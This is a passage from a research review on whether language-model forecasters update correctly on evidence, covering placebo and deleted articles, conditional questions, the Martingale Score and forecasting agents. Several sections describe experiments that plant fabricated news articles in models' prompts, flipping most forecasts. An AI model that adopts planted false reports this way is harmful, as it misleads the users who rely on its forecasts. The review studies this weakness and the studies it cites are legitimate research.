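| Strong evidence against | 1/9 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Decisive evidence for | 1,000 | 99% | 78% | 99.7% |
| Decisive evidence against | 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.03% |

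The two runs without an article measure how much forecasts vary without new evidence, and the placebo article identifies forecasters that neglect base rates. The experiment should include evidence both for and against the outcome because some models raise their forecasts whenever they read more about a topic. If all the articles were favourable, such a model would look responsive to evidence.

*Decisive evidence* is evidence that, if believed, should bring the probability close to 0 or 1, such as an announcement that the companies have completed the merger. The experimenter does not have to estimate a likelihood ratio, and a constant forecaster is easy to identify because it stays at 10 percent. But the test can miss a conservative forecaster, because one with *b* = 0.5 would also reach 99 percent if the likelihood ratio were a million instead of 1,000.

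Deleting an article from the prompt tests how much a model relies on evidence it would really have had. Often the forecast shouldn't change, though, because other articles may contain the same facts. If the prompt includes two newspaper reports of merger talks and one copied the other, deleting either should leave the forecast unchanged. A small change after a deletion therefore doesn't show that the model updates too little.

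### Movement without evidence

Models' answers to the same prompt vary a lot. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the probabilities models gave were on average 35 to 57 points higher after sentences that strengthened the case for a statement than after sentences that weakened it, so the models clearly responded. But when the researchers ran the same prompt twice on the models they hosted themselves, the two answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average.

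For the same models, 16 to 29 percent of the sentences left the stated probability unchanged. Rounding may explain some of this, because a model that tends to output round numbers can give 70 percent both before and after a small update. The sentences were labeled only for direction, so the experiment can't show whether the updates were the right size.

Chance moves forecasts up about as often as down, so this noise largely cancels out when a researcher averages signed changes. It does not cancel out of the average absolute change or the share of forecasts that cross 50 percent. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured this noise in forecasters built on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench. Two identical runs of one forecaster differed by 6 points on average, and 12 percent of its forecasts crossed 50 percent by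 chance.

Five invented articles supporting "yes" raised this forecaster's probabilities by 21.5 points on average, while five supporting "no" lowered them by only 9.7. But five balanced articles, used as a placebo, also raised its forecasts by 3.6 points. Relative to the placebo, the "yes" articles raised forecasts by 17.9 points and the "no" articles lowered them by 13.3, so the two effects are much closer than they were before the adjustment.

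The placebo was probably not entirely neutral. One question was whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025, and the forecaster's original answer was 15 percent. The balanced article on Tether mentioned subpoenas from regulators and repeated failures to meet reserve requirements. Anyone who believed it could reasonably raise that forecast. A placebo must have a likelihood ratio of 1, but an article that gives both sides equal space can have a much higher ratio when the event starts out unlikely.

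### Removing one article

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed evidence from the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. For each of 354 questions, they removed the retrieved news articles one at a time and compared the average of three answers to each shortened prompt with the average of three answers to the original. The stated probability changed by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of the 1,303 comparisons (35 percent).

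In 107 of those 460 cases, the model's written reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that an article can influence a forecast without detectably changing the reasoning. Across all the comparisons, the size of the change in the forecast correlated only weakly with the size of the change in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.22).

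Noise could account for many of these cases. If chance differences between averaged forecasts follow a bell curve, an average difference of about 4 points would put 35 percent of comparisons past the 5-point threshold. Lu and Zhang's forecaster, a different system, varied by more than that. All the comparisons for a question also share the same original forecast, so one unlucky set of original answers can make every deletion on that question look influential. If the forecast moved by chance, we would not expect the reasoning to contain an explanation for the change.

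Sarfati and colleagues also trained a statistical tool to estimate from the model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. In the 107 cases, this estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5 percent of the time. They take this as a sign that the model's internal activity reflected the article's absence. But the estimates came from the same runs as the forecasts, so they could also have reflected chance differences between those runs.

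The measure can also miss large updates. The questions are open-ended, and the model gives an answer and a probability that it is correct. If deleting an article makes the model switch from 60 percent confidence in one candidate to 60 percent confidence in another, the recorded change is zero. The model seems to depend heavily on its articles. It was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when they mentioned the correct answer and 26 to 33 percent of the time when they did not, although questions whose answers appear in the news may also be easier.

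### Inserting a fabricated article

Experimenters can provide strong evidence on any question by inventing articles. Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a misleading article for each of 489 questions. On 81 percent of the questions, the forecasting model adopted the false evidence and cited it. On 15 percent it mentioned the article but resisted it, and on 2.5 percent it adopted the evidence without mentioning it. These are shares of questions, so they do not show how far the forecasts moved or whether they moved too far.

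Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a similar test on five much stronger models: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 183 questions about stock returns and 308 from prediction markets and ForecastBench. For each question they chose a direction in advance, had another model write a news report of an invented event that pointed that way, and put the report first among five passages. They then counted how many of the forecasts originally pointing the other way had reversed.

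| What the model read | Stock forecasts reversed | Market forecasts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The fabricated article | 82% | 74% |
| No fabricated article | 17% | 5% |

These figures are pooled across three models on stocks and four on prediction markets. Individual models reversed between 73 and 97 percent of opposing forecasts. Weak initial forecasts cannot explain the result. On 83 stock questions where the original forecast was firmly opposed, one article still reversed about 76 percent of forecasts.

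A genuine article in the same position changed the model's decision about a third as often as the fabricated one did. The rates were 22 percent against 64 percent for stock forecasts, and 17 percent against 52 percent for market forecasts. Some of the 22 percent may be noise, since simply rerunning the model on a subset of the stock questions changed 18 percent of its decisions. The comparison shows that the models responded to the article's content and not just to the presence of an extra passage. It does not show that they trust fabrications more than real news, because the genuine articles were ordinary news from the same weeks, not written to push a forecast in a particular direction.

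The models also responded to the strength of the evidence. When Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in a genuine article, 32 percent of opposing stock forecasts reversed. Invented sports news reversed 51 percent of opposing forecasts, and invented political news reversed 88 percent. But reversals are a crude measure of updating because they depend on how far the original forecast was from the dividing line. An article can move two forecasts by the same amount and reverse only one. The same articles reversed 72 percent of opposing seven-day stock forecasts and 54 percent of 30-day ones. The lower 30-day rate could mean that the updates were smaller or that the original forecasts were further from zero.

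How models combine several articles is more revealing. On the 83 firmly opposed questions, three versions of the same invented story reversed no more forecasts than one did. That is how a forecaster should treat repetition. Lu and Zhang's smaller models moved further as the number of articles grew:

| Fabricated articles | Forecasts moved across 50% | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 13 points |
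| 3 | 70% | – |
| 5 | 74% | 21.5 points |
| 10 | 89% | 27 points |

Ten articles moved the average forecast about twice as far as one article did. That may not be too much, because the articles described developments from different angles and a reader could reasonably have taken some of them as independent corroboration. The counts of forecasts that crossed 50 percent also overstate the effect, because the five balanced articles alone moved 30 percent of eligible forecasts from below 50 percent to above it.

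The models did much worse with conflicting evidence. If a report with a likelihood ratio of 9 appears next to one with a ratio of 1/9, they cancel, and the forecast should not change. Zhang and Stadie gave models two fabricated articles that drew opposite conclusions from the same facts about a stock. Without any fabricated article, 68 percent of the predicted returns were too small for an investor to act on. With both articles, only 31 percent were too small, about the same as with one article. The typical predicted return was also nearly twice as large as it was without the articles. The model's explanation mentioned the conflict in 83 percent of cases, but the forecast still favored one side.

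These large movements contrast with the underreaction that EvolveCast reports for small models. But these articles bore directly on the question, whereas many of EvolveCast's real headlines probably contained little information about it.

### Is it an error to follow a fabricated report?

Only the experimenter knows that the inserted article is false. Most news reports are true, and if a forecaster ignored every report it could not verify, its forecasts would barely change. The experimenter should therefore work out how far the forecast should move given that a report might be false.

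Bayes' rule gives a simple upper limit. The likelihood ratio of a report is

$$\frac{P(\text{report if yes})}{P(\text{report if no})} \le \frac{1}{P(\text{report if no})},$$

because the probability on top cannot exceed 1. If a false report of a merger appears for one in every 100 mergers that will not happen, the likelihood ratio of such a report is at most 100. This is true even if the report describes something decisive, such as a signed and completed deal. The highest forecasts that a report can justify are:

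| Chance of a false report | Highest likelihood ratio | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

This limit depends on how likely the event was before the report, so the share of all news that is true does not determine it. Suppose an outlet reports every merger that will happen and falsely reports one in 100 of those that won't. Then 99 percent of its merger reports are true for companies that had a 50 percent chance of merging, but only about half are true for companies that had a 1 percent chance. A forecaster should therefore be more suspicious of surprising reports, even from the same outlet.

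In one of Lu and Zhang's tests, five fabricated articles raised the forecast that Tether would become insolvent from 15 to 95 percent. This increase multiplies the odds by about 108, which is justified only if such a set of false reports would appear for fewer than one in 108 solvent companies like Tether. One of the articles claimed that Tether had filed for bankruptcy. A forecast of 95 percent would be reasonable if a major news agency had published that claim, but not if it came only from an unknown website.

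Lu and Zhang attributed identical articles to major news agencies, to obscure websites and to the outlets that appeared most often in their archive. The forecaster barely distinguished between them, with average shifts of 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 points. Whatever the correct shift was, it should have been smaller for an obscure website. The model's judgement may not be entirely at fault, because the system condensed each article into bullet points before forecasting and may have dropped the publisher's name. Kim and colleagues found that even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o reported higher confidence when the evidence was more credible.

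Stronger models can often tell which of several passages is most suspicious, but they have trouble judging from the text alone whether a passage is suspicious enough to reject. When Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models said yes to 98 percent of fabricated passages and 46 percent of genuine ones. A "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, so if one passage in 100 is fabricated, it raises the probability that a given passage is fabricated from 1 percent to about 2. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94 percent of the time.

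The models' doubts about fabricated events also had little effect on their forecasts. In the forecasts that Zhang and Stadie examined from their simplest system, the fabricated event was the stated reason 95 percent of the time, and only 6 percent of the explanations included any doubt that it had happened.

Other coverage can supply the missing information about a report's reliability. Suppose another newspaper would have covered a real bankruptcy with 90 percent probability. The absence of a story there has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, which would reduce a likelihood ratio of 100 from the original report to a combined ratio of about 10. In a re-creation of AIA Forecaster, which combines the forecasts of several agents, the supervising model's output mentioned in 29 percent of runs that the evidence for the event came from a single report or that the event was missing from other coverage.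 The system let the supervising model override the agents' average only when that model was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

Inserted articles can greatly change the accuracy of the forecasts a user receives. Zhang and Stadie chose the direction of each article without knowing the outcome, so the articles carried no real information. On stock questions, articles that happened to point the wrong way reduced the share of forecasts with the right direction from 50 to 15 percent, while articles that happened to point the right way raised it from 46 to 86 percent. These effects mostly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at 48 percent without the articles and 52 percent with them, so a benchmark that reported only average accuracy would have missed them.

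*Implausible reports.* If models took prior plausibility into account, they should resist a report more strongly when it is absurd. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions about medical trials after replacing the real treatment with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. There is no prior evidence about a nonsense word, but there is strong evidence against treating patients with a poison such as mustard gas. The models nevertheless answered much the same way in each case. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, each model chose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the substitutes than for the real treatments.

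This may not be the near-total neglect of the prior that it appears to be, because the questions began with "given these studies". A model could reasonably have interpreted that as a request to summarise the trials, however credible it judged them. Mo and colleagues point out that we usually want models to stay faithful to the documents they receive. A forecasting question makes the test fairer because it is about what will happen, not what an article says.

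Real news articles can also mislead a forecaster. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) tested four models on 150 questions with and without up to ten genuine news excerpts. Averaged over the models, the excerpts raised accuracy on finance questions from 47 to 59 percent but lowered it on entertainment questions from 63 to 49 percent. Accuracy over all six subjects barely changed, from 64 to 62 percent. Each subject had only 25 questions, so chance could explain much of these differences. The Brier scores are less trustworthy than the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 scored 0.40 on geopolitics while answering 88 percent of the questions correctly, but its score could not have exceeded 0.34 if it had given each of its answers a probability of at least 50 percent.

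One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June 2025. Without news, the model answered no with 85 percent confidence. After reading headlines that said tariffs were likely to rise to 150 percent, it answered yes with 65 percent confidence. The tariffs did not rise that far. Raising the probability of yes from 15 to 65 percent would be correct only if such headlines were about 10 times as likely to appear when tariffs were going to exceed 150 percent as when they were not. That ratio is hard to defend, because speculation about higher tariffs is common in a trade dispute whether or not they arrive. The outcome alone does not prove that the update was too large.

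In another failure, a model updated on evidence about the wrong event. It correctly predicted that applications to an academic programme called MATS would open in March, then changed its answer after reading articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also abbreviated MATS. An experimenter who measured only the size of the change would miss this error.

### Evidence that is supposed instead of reported

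Researchers can avoid the problem of trust by asking a *conditional question*, which has the model suppose that something has happened. An example is "If the two companies are in talks, will they merge by the end of the year?" The prompt contains no news report, so the forecast doesn't depend on whether the model treats a source as reliable.

Conditional questions can show whether a small update after an article comes from distrust. Suppose a model gives the merger a 55 percent chance if the companies are in talks and 5 percent if they are not. After reading the newspaper report, it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the talks are real. If the report matters only because of what it reveals about the talks, the model's forecast should be

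$$0.8 \times 55\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 45\%.$$

If it answers 30 percent instead, distrust of the newspaper is not the reason, because the 80 percent already allows for it.

This works only if models can answer conditional questions well, which there is some reason to doubt. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before the post and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than the best human forecasters at these questions. This account is second-hand, and the test used older models. It also doesn't show how much harder the conditional questions were for people.

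The same experts described a related failure, in which a model told to adopt the view that AI will advance quickly raises its estimates on all questions about AI without working out what that view implies. The size of each increase has little to do with the question.

Conditional questions also need careful wording, because "if" can mean two things. If we learn that a newspaper has reported merger talks, the merger becomes more likely, since newspapers report talks more often when a merger is coming. In the running example, its probability rises from 10 to 50 percent. If somebody forces the newspaper to print the story, the probability stays at 10 percent. In an experiment with a fabricated article, the experimenter knows that the story was planted and that 10 percent is still right, but a model that trusts the newspaper should say 50.

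Ordinary events rarely reveal the effect of an intervention, because we see only one version of history. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, addressed this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. They can save a game, change one thing, and let it continue. In two pilot tests, they told nine models that a civilisation had become a republic or had received 500 gold. Knowing about the change improved every model's average Brier score on the altered games, by 0.013 to 0.062.

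They also ran a placebo with Claude Opus 4.5, using a conditional phrase that changed nothing. The model's Brier score was 0.165 with the phrase and 0.169 without it, so the word "if" evidently did little harm by itself. The change of government raised the score to 0.360. This increase is harder to interpret because the Brier score measures error, not how far the forecast moved. The model may have updated by the wrong amount, or the altered games may have been harder to predict.

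Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, measured the size of updates directly, also in Freeciv. They continued each saved game with and without a change, such as extra money or a friendlier attitude towards a rival, to find the real effect. They then asked eleven models to forecast both versions. If *d* is the real effect on some quantity and *d̂* is the change in the model's forecast, their score is

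$$1 - \frac{\sum |\hat d - d|}{\sum |d|}.$$

A model that predicts every effect exactly scores 1. One that always predicts either half the effect or one and a half times the effect scores 0.5. A model whose forecast never changes scores 0, and one that predicts more than twice every effect scores below 0.

In the main setting, all eleven models scored below 0, so a forecaster that ignored the changes would have beaten all of them. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3. Randomness in the games limits the best possible score to about 0.39, but it can't explain negative scores. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but 17 to 35 percent of their predictions with the correct direction were more than twice the real effect.

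The models also changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo (a change with little or no effect on the game) as after a real change. Noise may explain much of that movement. A version of GPT-5.6 with software tools and a manual on the game did far better, scoring 0.13 and changing its forecasts much less after placebos than after real changes. It saw the same reports of each game as the other models, so better knowledge of how the game works, or better tools for calculating effects, can correct much of the overreaction.

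## Whether forecasts move while the model reasons

A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it states a probability, and its forecast may change as it writes even though it gets no new evidence. The martingale property implies that nobody should be able to predict the direction of that change from the starting forecast. Researchers have tested this by tracking forecasts through the reasoning, by making a model answer without reasoning, and by asking it the same question many times in a row.

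### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues regress the change in a model's belief on the belief it started from:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{error}.$$

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. Here are two models that start with the same beliefs on four questions:

| Question | Before reasoning | Model A, after | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
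| 1 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The starting beliefs differ from their average of 50 by −30, −10, 10 and 30 points. Model A's beliefs change by −10, −5, 5 and 10. Multiplying each difference by the matching change and adding the products gives 700. Dividing that by the sum of the squared differences, 2,000, gives *M* = 0.35, so for a belief that starts 10 points higher, the change is on average 3.5 points higher. Model B's beliefs change by 10, −10, −10 and 10, so the products cancel and *M* = 0, even though its beliefs move more in total than model A's.

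He et al. call a positive score *entrenchment*, because the model becomes more confident in whatever it already leaned towards. A negative score means reasoning moves beliefs towards the middle.

The score leaves out the intercept β₀, which should also be zero. If every forecast starts between 60 and 90 percent and reasoning adds 5 points to each, the model becomes more entrenched on every question but scores 0. Rewording half of the questions so that "yes" becomes "no" would make the same behaviour score above zero. The result therefore depends on having some questions where the model leans towards "yes" and others where it leans towards "no".

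### Forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in three domains. The first was forecasting, with questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The second was contested opinions, taken from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. In the third, models read the abstract and reviews of a machine-learning paper and judged whether a conference would accept the paper.

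Each model either reasoned step by step (*chain of thought*) or debated a copy of itself that took the opposite side. It received no special instructions, instructions to consider that it might be wrong, or instructions to argue only for its existing belief. These choices make 108 combinations, each with more than 100 questions.

A second model, usually GPT-4o, acted as judge and assigned a probability to each step of the reasoning. It was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including a starting belief from before the first step. That starting number may therefore partly reflect GPT-4o's own view of the question. GPT-4o also had the whole text when it gave the number, so the conclusion could have influenced it. Other judges' readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but this agreement doesn't rule out faults that the judges share.

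With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.103 on contested opinions. Each score covers a single step of reasoning. If beliefs centre on 50 percent, a score of 0.037 corresponds to a move from 60 percent to 60.4 percent. If the effect compounded at the same rate for ten steps, the forecast would reach 64 percent, or 77 percent with a score of 0.103.

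In the forecasting domain, the score changed with the instructions as it should if it measures entrenchment. It averaged 0.018 when the model was prompted to criticize itself, 0.031 with no instructions and 0.062 when it was prompted to argue only for its existing view. The other two domains showed no such consistent pattern.

None of the 18 scores for debate on forecasting was statistically significant, and 12 were negative. This is weak evidence that debate makes models update correctly. Some of these scores were larger than chain-of-thought scores that were significant, so the estimates must be less precise. Beliefs also moved less in debate, which left less movement to predict. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which ordinary debate satisfies the martingale property, and so would score zero, but does not make the debaters' answers more likely to be correct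 on average.

Values of *M* further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. For chain of thought on forecasting, the fitted Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at *M* = 0 and above it at *M* = 0.04. A constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, so these models did little or no better than that. Strengthening a leaning that carries no information worsens the expected Brier score. For example, if events happen half the time, moving from 60 to 70 percent raises it from 0.26 to 0.29. The link between *M* and accuracy might disappear for a model whose first forecasts are informative, and He and colleagues did not establish it for paper reviews.

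### Entrenchment or correction

A constant forecaster scores exactly zero, so a good score is no evidence that a model's reasoning does anything.

A positive score can also come from reasoning that improves the forecast. Suppose a model's first forecasts cover only a fraction *s* of the distance from 50 percent to the correct probability, and reasoning then takes them all the way. Over the whole chain of reasoning,

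$$M = \frac{1}{s} - 1.$$

With *s* = 0.8, the model's first forecast is 70 percent when it should be 75, and *M* is 0.25. The score correctly indicates an error, since a Bayesian's first forecasts would not be predictably too close to 50 percent. But the error is in the first forecast, and a model that stopped revising its forecasts would get a better score without correcting it.

There is some evidence that reasoning corrects a poor first estimate, and some that it only makes the model more confident in that estimate. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits the first reading. It reports that models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated after they had answered than before, especially in mathematics, though the gains were generally modest. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) fits the second,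 describing how the open model gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe" to "fairly sure" about a wrong date. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this. If a model's first guess is already in its text as it writes each new sentence, text that agrees with the guess accumulates. The model's confidence then grows with the length of the reasoning, while its chance of being right stays the same.

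He and colleagues found that beliefs ended slightly closer to the outcome on average. This does not necessarily indicate correction, because they measured closeness by the absolute difference between belief and outcome, which rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 60 percent chance, raising the forecast from 60 to 100 percent reduces the expected difference from 48 to 40 points, but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40.

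Researchers could use outcomes differently to determine whether reasoning corrected the first forecasts or entrenched the model in them. They would subtract the first forecast from the outcome and regress the difference on the first forecast. The slope measures how much the first forecasts needed to move. If that slope and *M* over the whole chain are both 0.25, reasoning made the right correction. If the slope is zero while *M* is still 0.25, the first forecasts needed no such correction and the model entrenched itself.

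### Noise in the first reading

Random error in the "before" number pushes the score down. If the judge happens to read the first belief as too high, the later change looks like a fall. For a perfect Bayesian whose true starting beliefs have variance *V*, independent reading errors with variance σ² give

$$M = \frac{-\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}.$$

If starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and reading errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the errors bias the score by −0.06. A model with a true score of 0.06 would then appear almost perfectly rational. The test against outcomes is less vulnerable to these errors because they lower both slopes by the same amount.

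Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, checked the problem on a simulated Bayesian agent. With noisy readings, it scored −0.035, as if it overreacted to evidence. Their correction uses the belief from one step earlier:

$$\tilde M = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(b_{t+1}-b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\operatorname{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}.$$

An error in reading the earlier belief doesn't affect the change from *t* to *t* + 1, so it can't create a false link between that reading and the change. The corrected score was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The method needs at least three readings with independent errors.

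The errors in the study by He and colleagues may not be independent, because one judge filled in all the steps at once. An error shared by every step would cancel out of the changes and only pull the slope towards zero. Random noise therefore can't explain the study's positive scores, but a systematic error could. The judge reported its own belief, which may have strengthened simply because it read more argument for one side.

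Averaging several answers also reduces noise. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, averaged three forecasts from each of seven models at each of four levels of background information. Measurement error made up only 4 percent of the variance in the starting forecasts, and correcting for it changed the slope relating improvement to starting forecast from −0.582 to −0.564.

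Another reason that slope was so negative is that Jenkins and Cardei scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the correct outcome, so a forecast that started at 90 percent could improve by only 10 percentage points. A standard remedy, proposed by the statistician Oldham, correlates the change with the average of the first and last values, and it moved the correlation from −0.55 to −0.02. Applying it to the Martingale Score would be a mistake, because a Bayesian's forecasts spread out towards 0 and 1 as it learns. Its changes are therefore positively correlated with that average, and a perfect forecaster would look entrenched.

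### When new data arrive

He et al. measured reasoning alone and left external evidence to future work, so their scores do not show how a model responds to news. A model could reinforce its first opinion when reasoning without new information and still revise that opinion readily after reading a news article.

Akke and colleagues found a similar result in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of experiments to find the best protein, molecule or set of reaction conditions, and received the results of each batch before choosing the next. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to extract the models' beliefs from their reasoning. After correction for noise, the scores were negative at every step, and beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted to the data.

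The objection about timid first forecasts applies in reverse to the negative scores. If the models began too confident in their knowledge of chemistry, sensible responses to the data would also pull their beliefs back. The beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as they did later, which fits either explanation.

### Answers given before any reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues tested what reasoning adds by comparing a model's answers with and without it. They used Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a larger relative of the model in their article-removal experiment. To prevent reasoning, they inserted an empty reasoning section after each prompt, so that the model had to answer at once. They collected ten answers of each kind per question.

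| Question set | Correlation of confidence with and without reasoning | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test questions | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the OpenForesight questions and by less on the others. It mostly made the model favour its leading candidate more strongly. When the answer the model was forced to give before reasoning was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4 percent of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecast is largely fixed before reasoning begins.

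The correlations make the forecasts look more stable than they are, because the model states its confidence in whichever answer it gives. On a third or more of the questions it gave a different answer after reasoning, so its forecast changed even if its confidence did not. *CALIBER* (2026) argues that confidence before reasoning measures whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards measures whether this particular answer is correct. Confidence can also change when the correlation is high. If it varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, then even at a correlation of 0.9, confidence before and after reasoning typically differs by about 9 points.

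Some of the changed answers are probably noise. When Sarfati and colleagues repeatedly asked the smaller model the same question, between 30 and 66 percent of its answers matched its most common one, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

A forecast that is settled early can still depend on the evidence. The test forces an answer after the model has processed the whole prompt, which for OpenForesight questions usually includes five news articles. Those articles can affect the forecast before the model writes any reasoning, so the test does not show that the forecast was fixed before the model processed them. The smaller model's forecasts did change when articles were removed or fabricated ones were added.

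To find out when the model updates, researchers would have to run the forced-answer test with and without an article. In the merger example, suppose the model gives 10 percent without the newspaper report, whether or not it reasons. With the report, it gives 25 percent immediately and 50 percent after reasoning. Half of the update in log-odds then comes from reading the report and half from reasoning. If the model instead gave 25 percent both times with the report, more reasoning would not correct its underreaction to the evidence.

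How much reasoning matters also depends on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A statistical tool could predict the models' final answers from their internal activity early in the reasoning, especially on easy questions that tested recall. On difficult science questions with several steps, the reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer. Stopping the reasoning once the tool's confidence was high shortened the text by up to 80 percent on the easy questions and 30 percent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

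*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not find the answer readable this early in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, though it used a somewhat different method. Its results also suggest that such a tool may detect the option the model is about to mention instead of the one it will choose. The forced-answer test avoids that problem because the model has to answer.

Reasoning helped much more in ProteinWorld, where models had to combine numbers. News questions rarely come with likelihood ratios to multiply, which may be why reasoning added so little to Eternis-Forecaster's forecasts.

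### Drift over repeated answers

A forecast can also change just because the model has already answered. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one response. Each answer was supposed to be a random draw from the probabilities the model gave the options. The model's own answers contain no new evidence about the question, so those probabilities should stay the same on average.

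They read the probabilities directly from the model's output, which avoids errors from a judge. To measure drift, they compared the probabilities for the next answer with the average probabilities several answers later. In an example with Llama, the probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Both models showed early drift on questions from three benchmarks.

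Settling down did not make the answers more accurate. On a common-sense test, Llama chose the right option 78 percent of the time when asked once, but the most frequent option in its long list of answers was right only 50 percent of the time. Putting five answers from separate runs into the prompt reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78 percent. Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian updating.

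They also asked a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo to solve mathematics and science problems repeatedly. The solutions changed most at the start and became more alike later. This experiment compared numerical representations of the text, not probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about how a forecast would move.

The drift may differ in size in forecasts or in larger models, but it can distort a common way of measuring updates. If a researcher asks for a probability, supplies an article and asks again in the same chat, part of the change may come from the repetition. Running the original prompt again in a new chat measures the noise floor but not this effect. The researcher also needs a control chat that asks for the probability twice with no article in between.

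## Forecasting agents that follow the news for weeks

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher chose the evidence and when the model had to respond to it. A forecasting agent, a language model with search tools and often a memory, makes those choices itself. An agent that tracks hundreds of questions for months can fail to update a forecast because it gave the news too little weight or never searched for it.

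### Replaying three months of news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news of early 2026, one day at a time, to models whose training data ended earlier. It used 330 questions generated from Al Jazeera articles, including one on who would be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister. Every question opened on December 24, 2025, and the last resolved on March 28. Agents searched a stored archive that began with about 7.1 million articles and gained 244,000 more during the replay. They could not search the live web, because search engines' date filters let later information through. In one trial, a search restricted to January returned a page naming the medallists of an Olympic race held in February.

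On each simulated day, an agent can search, read and take notes for as long as it likes. Only two actions affect the simulation: submitting a forecast and moving on to the next day. A forecast lists up to five possible answers, with probabilities that add up to at most 1. When a question resolves, the agent sees the correct answer and its score:

$$1-\sum_{o}(p_o-y_o)^2.$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the probability given to answer *o*, and *y*<sub>o</sub> is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the correct answer even if the agent did not name it. An agent scores 1 if it puts all its probability on the correct answer, 0 if it makes no forecast, and −1 if it puts all its probability on a wrong answer.

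Goel and colleagues told agents to maximise a time-weighted version of the score, which averages it over all the days a question is open. An outdated forecast keeps counting until the agent replaces it, but the penalty for a short delay is small. Suppose a question asks which company will buy a firm, and news raises the correct probability for one candidate from 10 to 50 percent. An agent that names only this candidate has an expected daily score of 0.25 if it moves to 50 percent and 0.09 if it stays at 10. On a question open for 60 days, a ten-day delay lowers its expected final score by only about 0.027.

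The design also leaves out the easiest test of updating, which is whether a forecaster responds to decisive evidence. Goel and colleagues set each resolution date to the earliest day on which public evidence settled the answer, so such evidence should rarely arrive while a question is still open.

### When agents revised and whether it helped

OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best of the five models tested. By the end, the answer to which it gave the highest probability was correct on 25 percent of the questions. That figure is low partly because the questions had no fixed options and the researchers had removed the easy ones.

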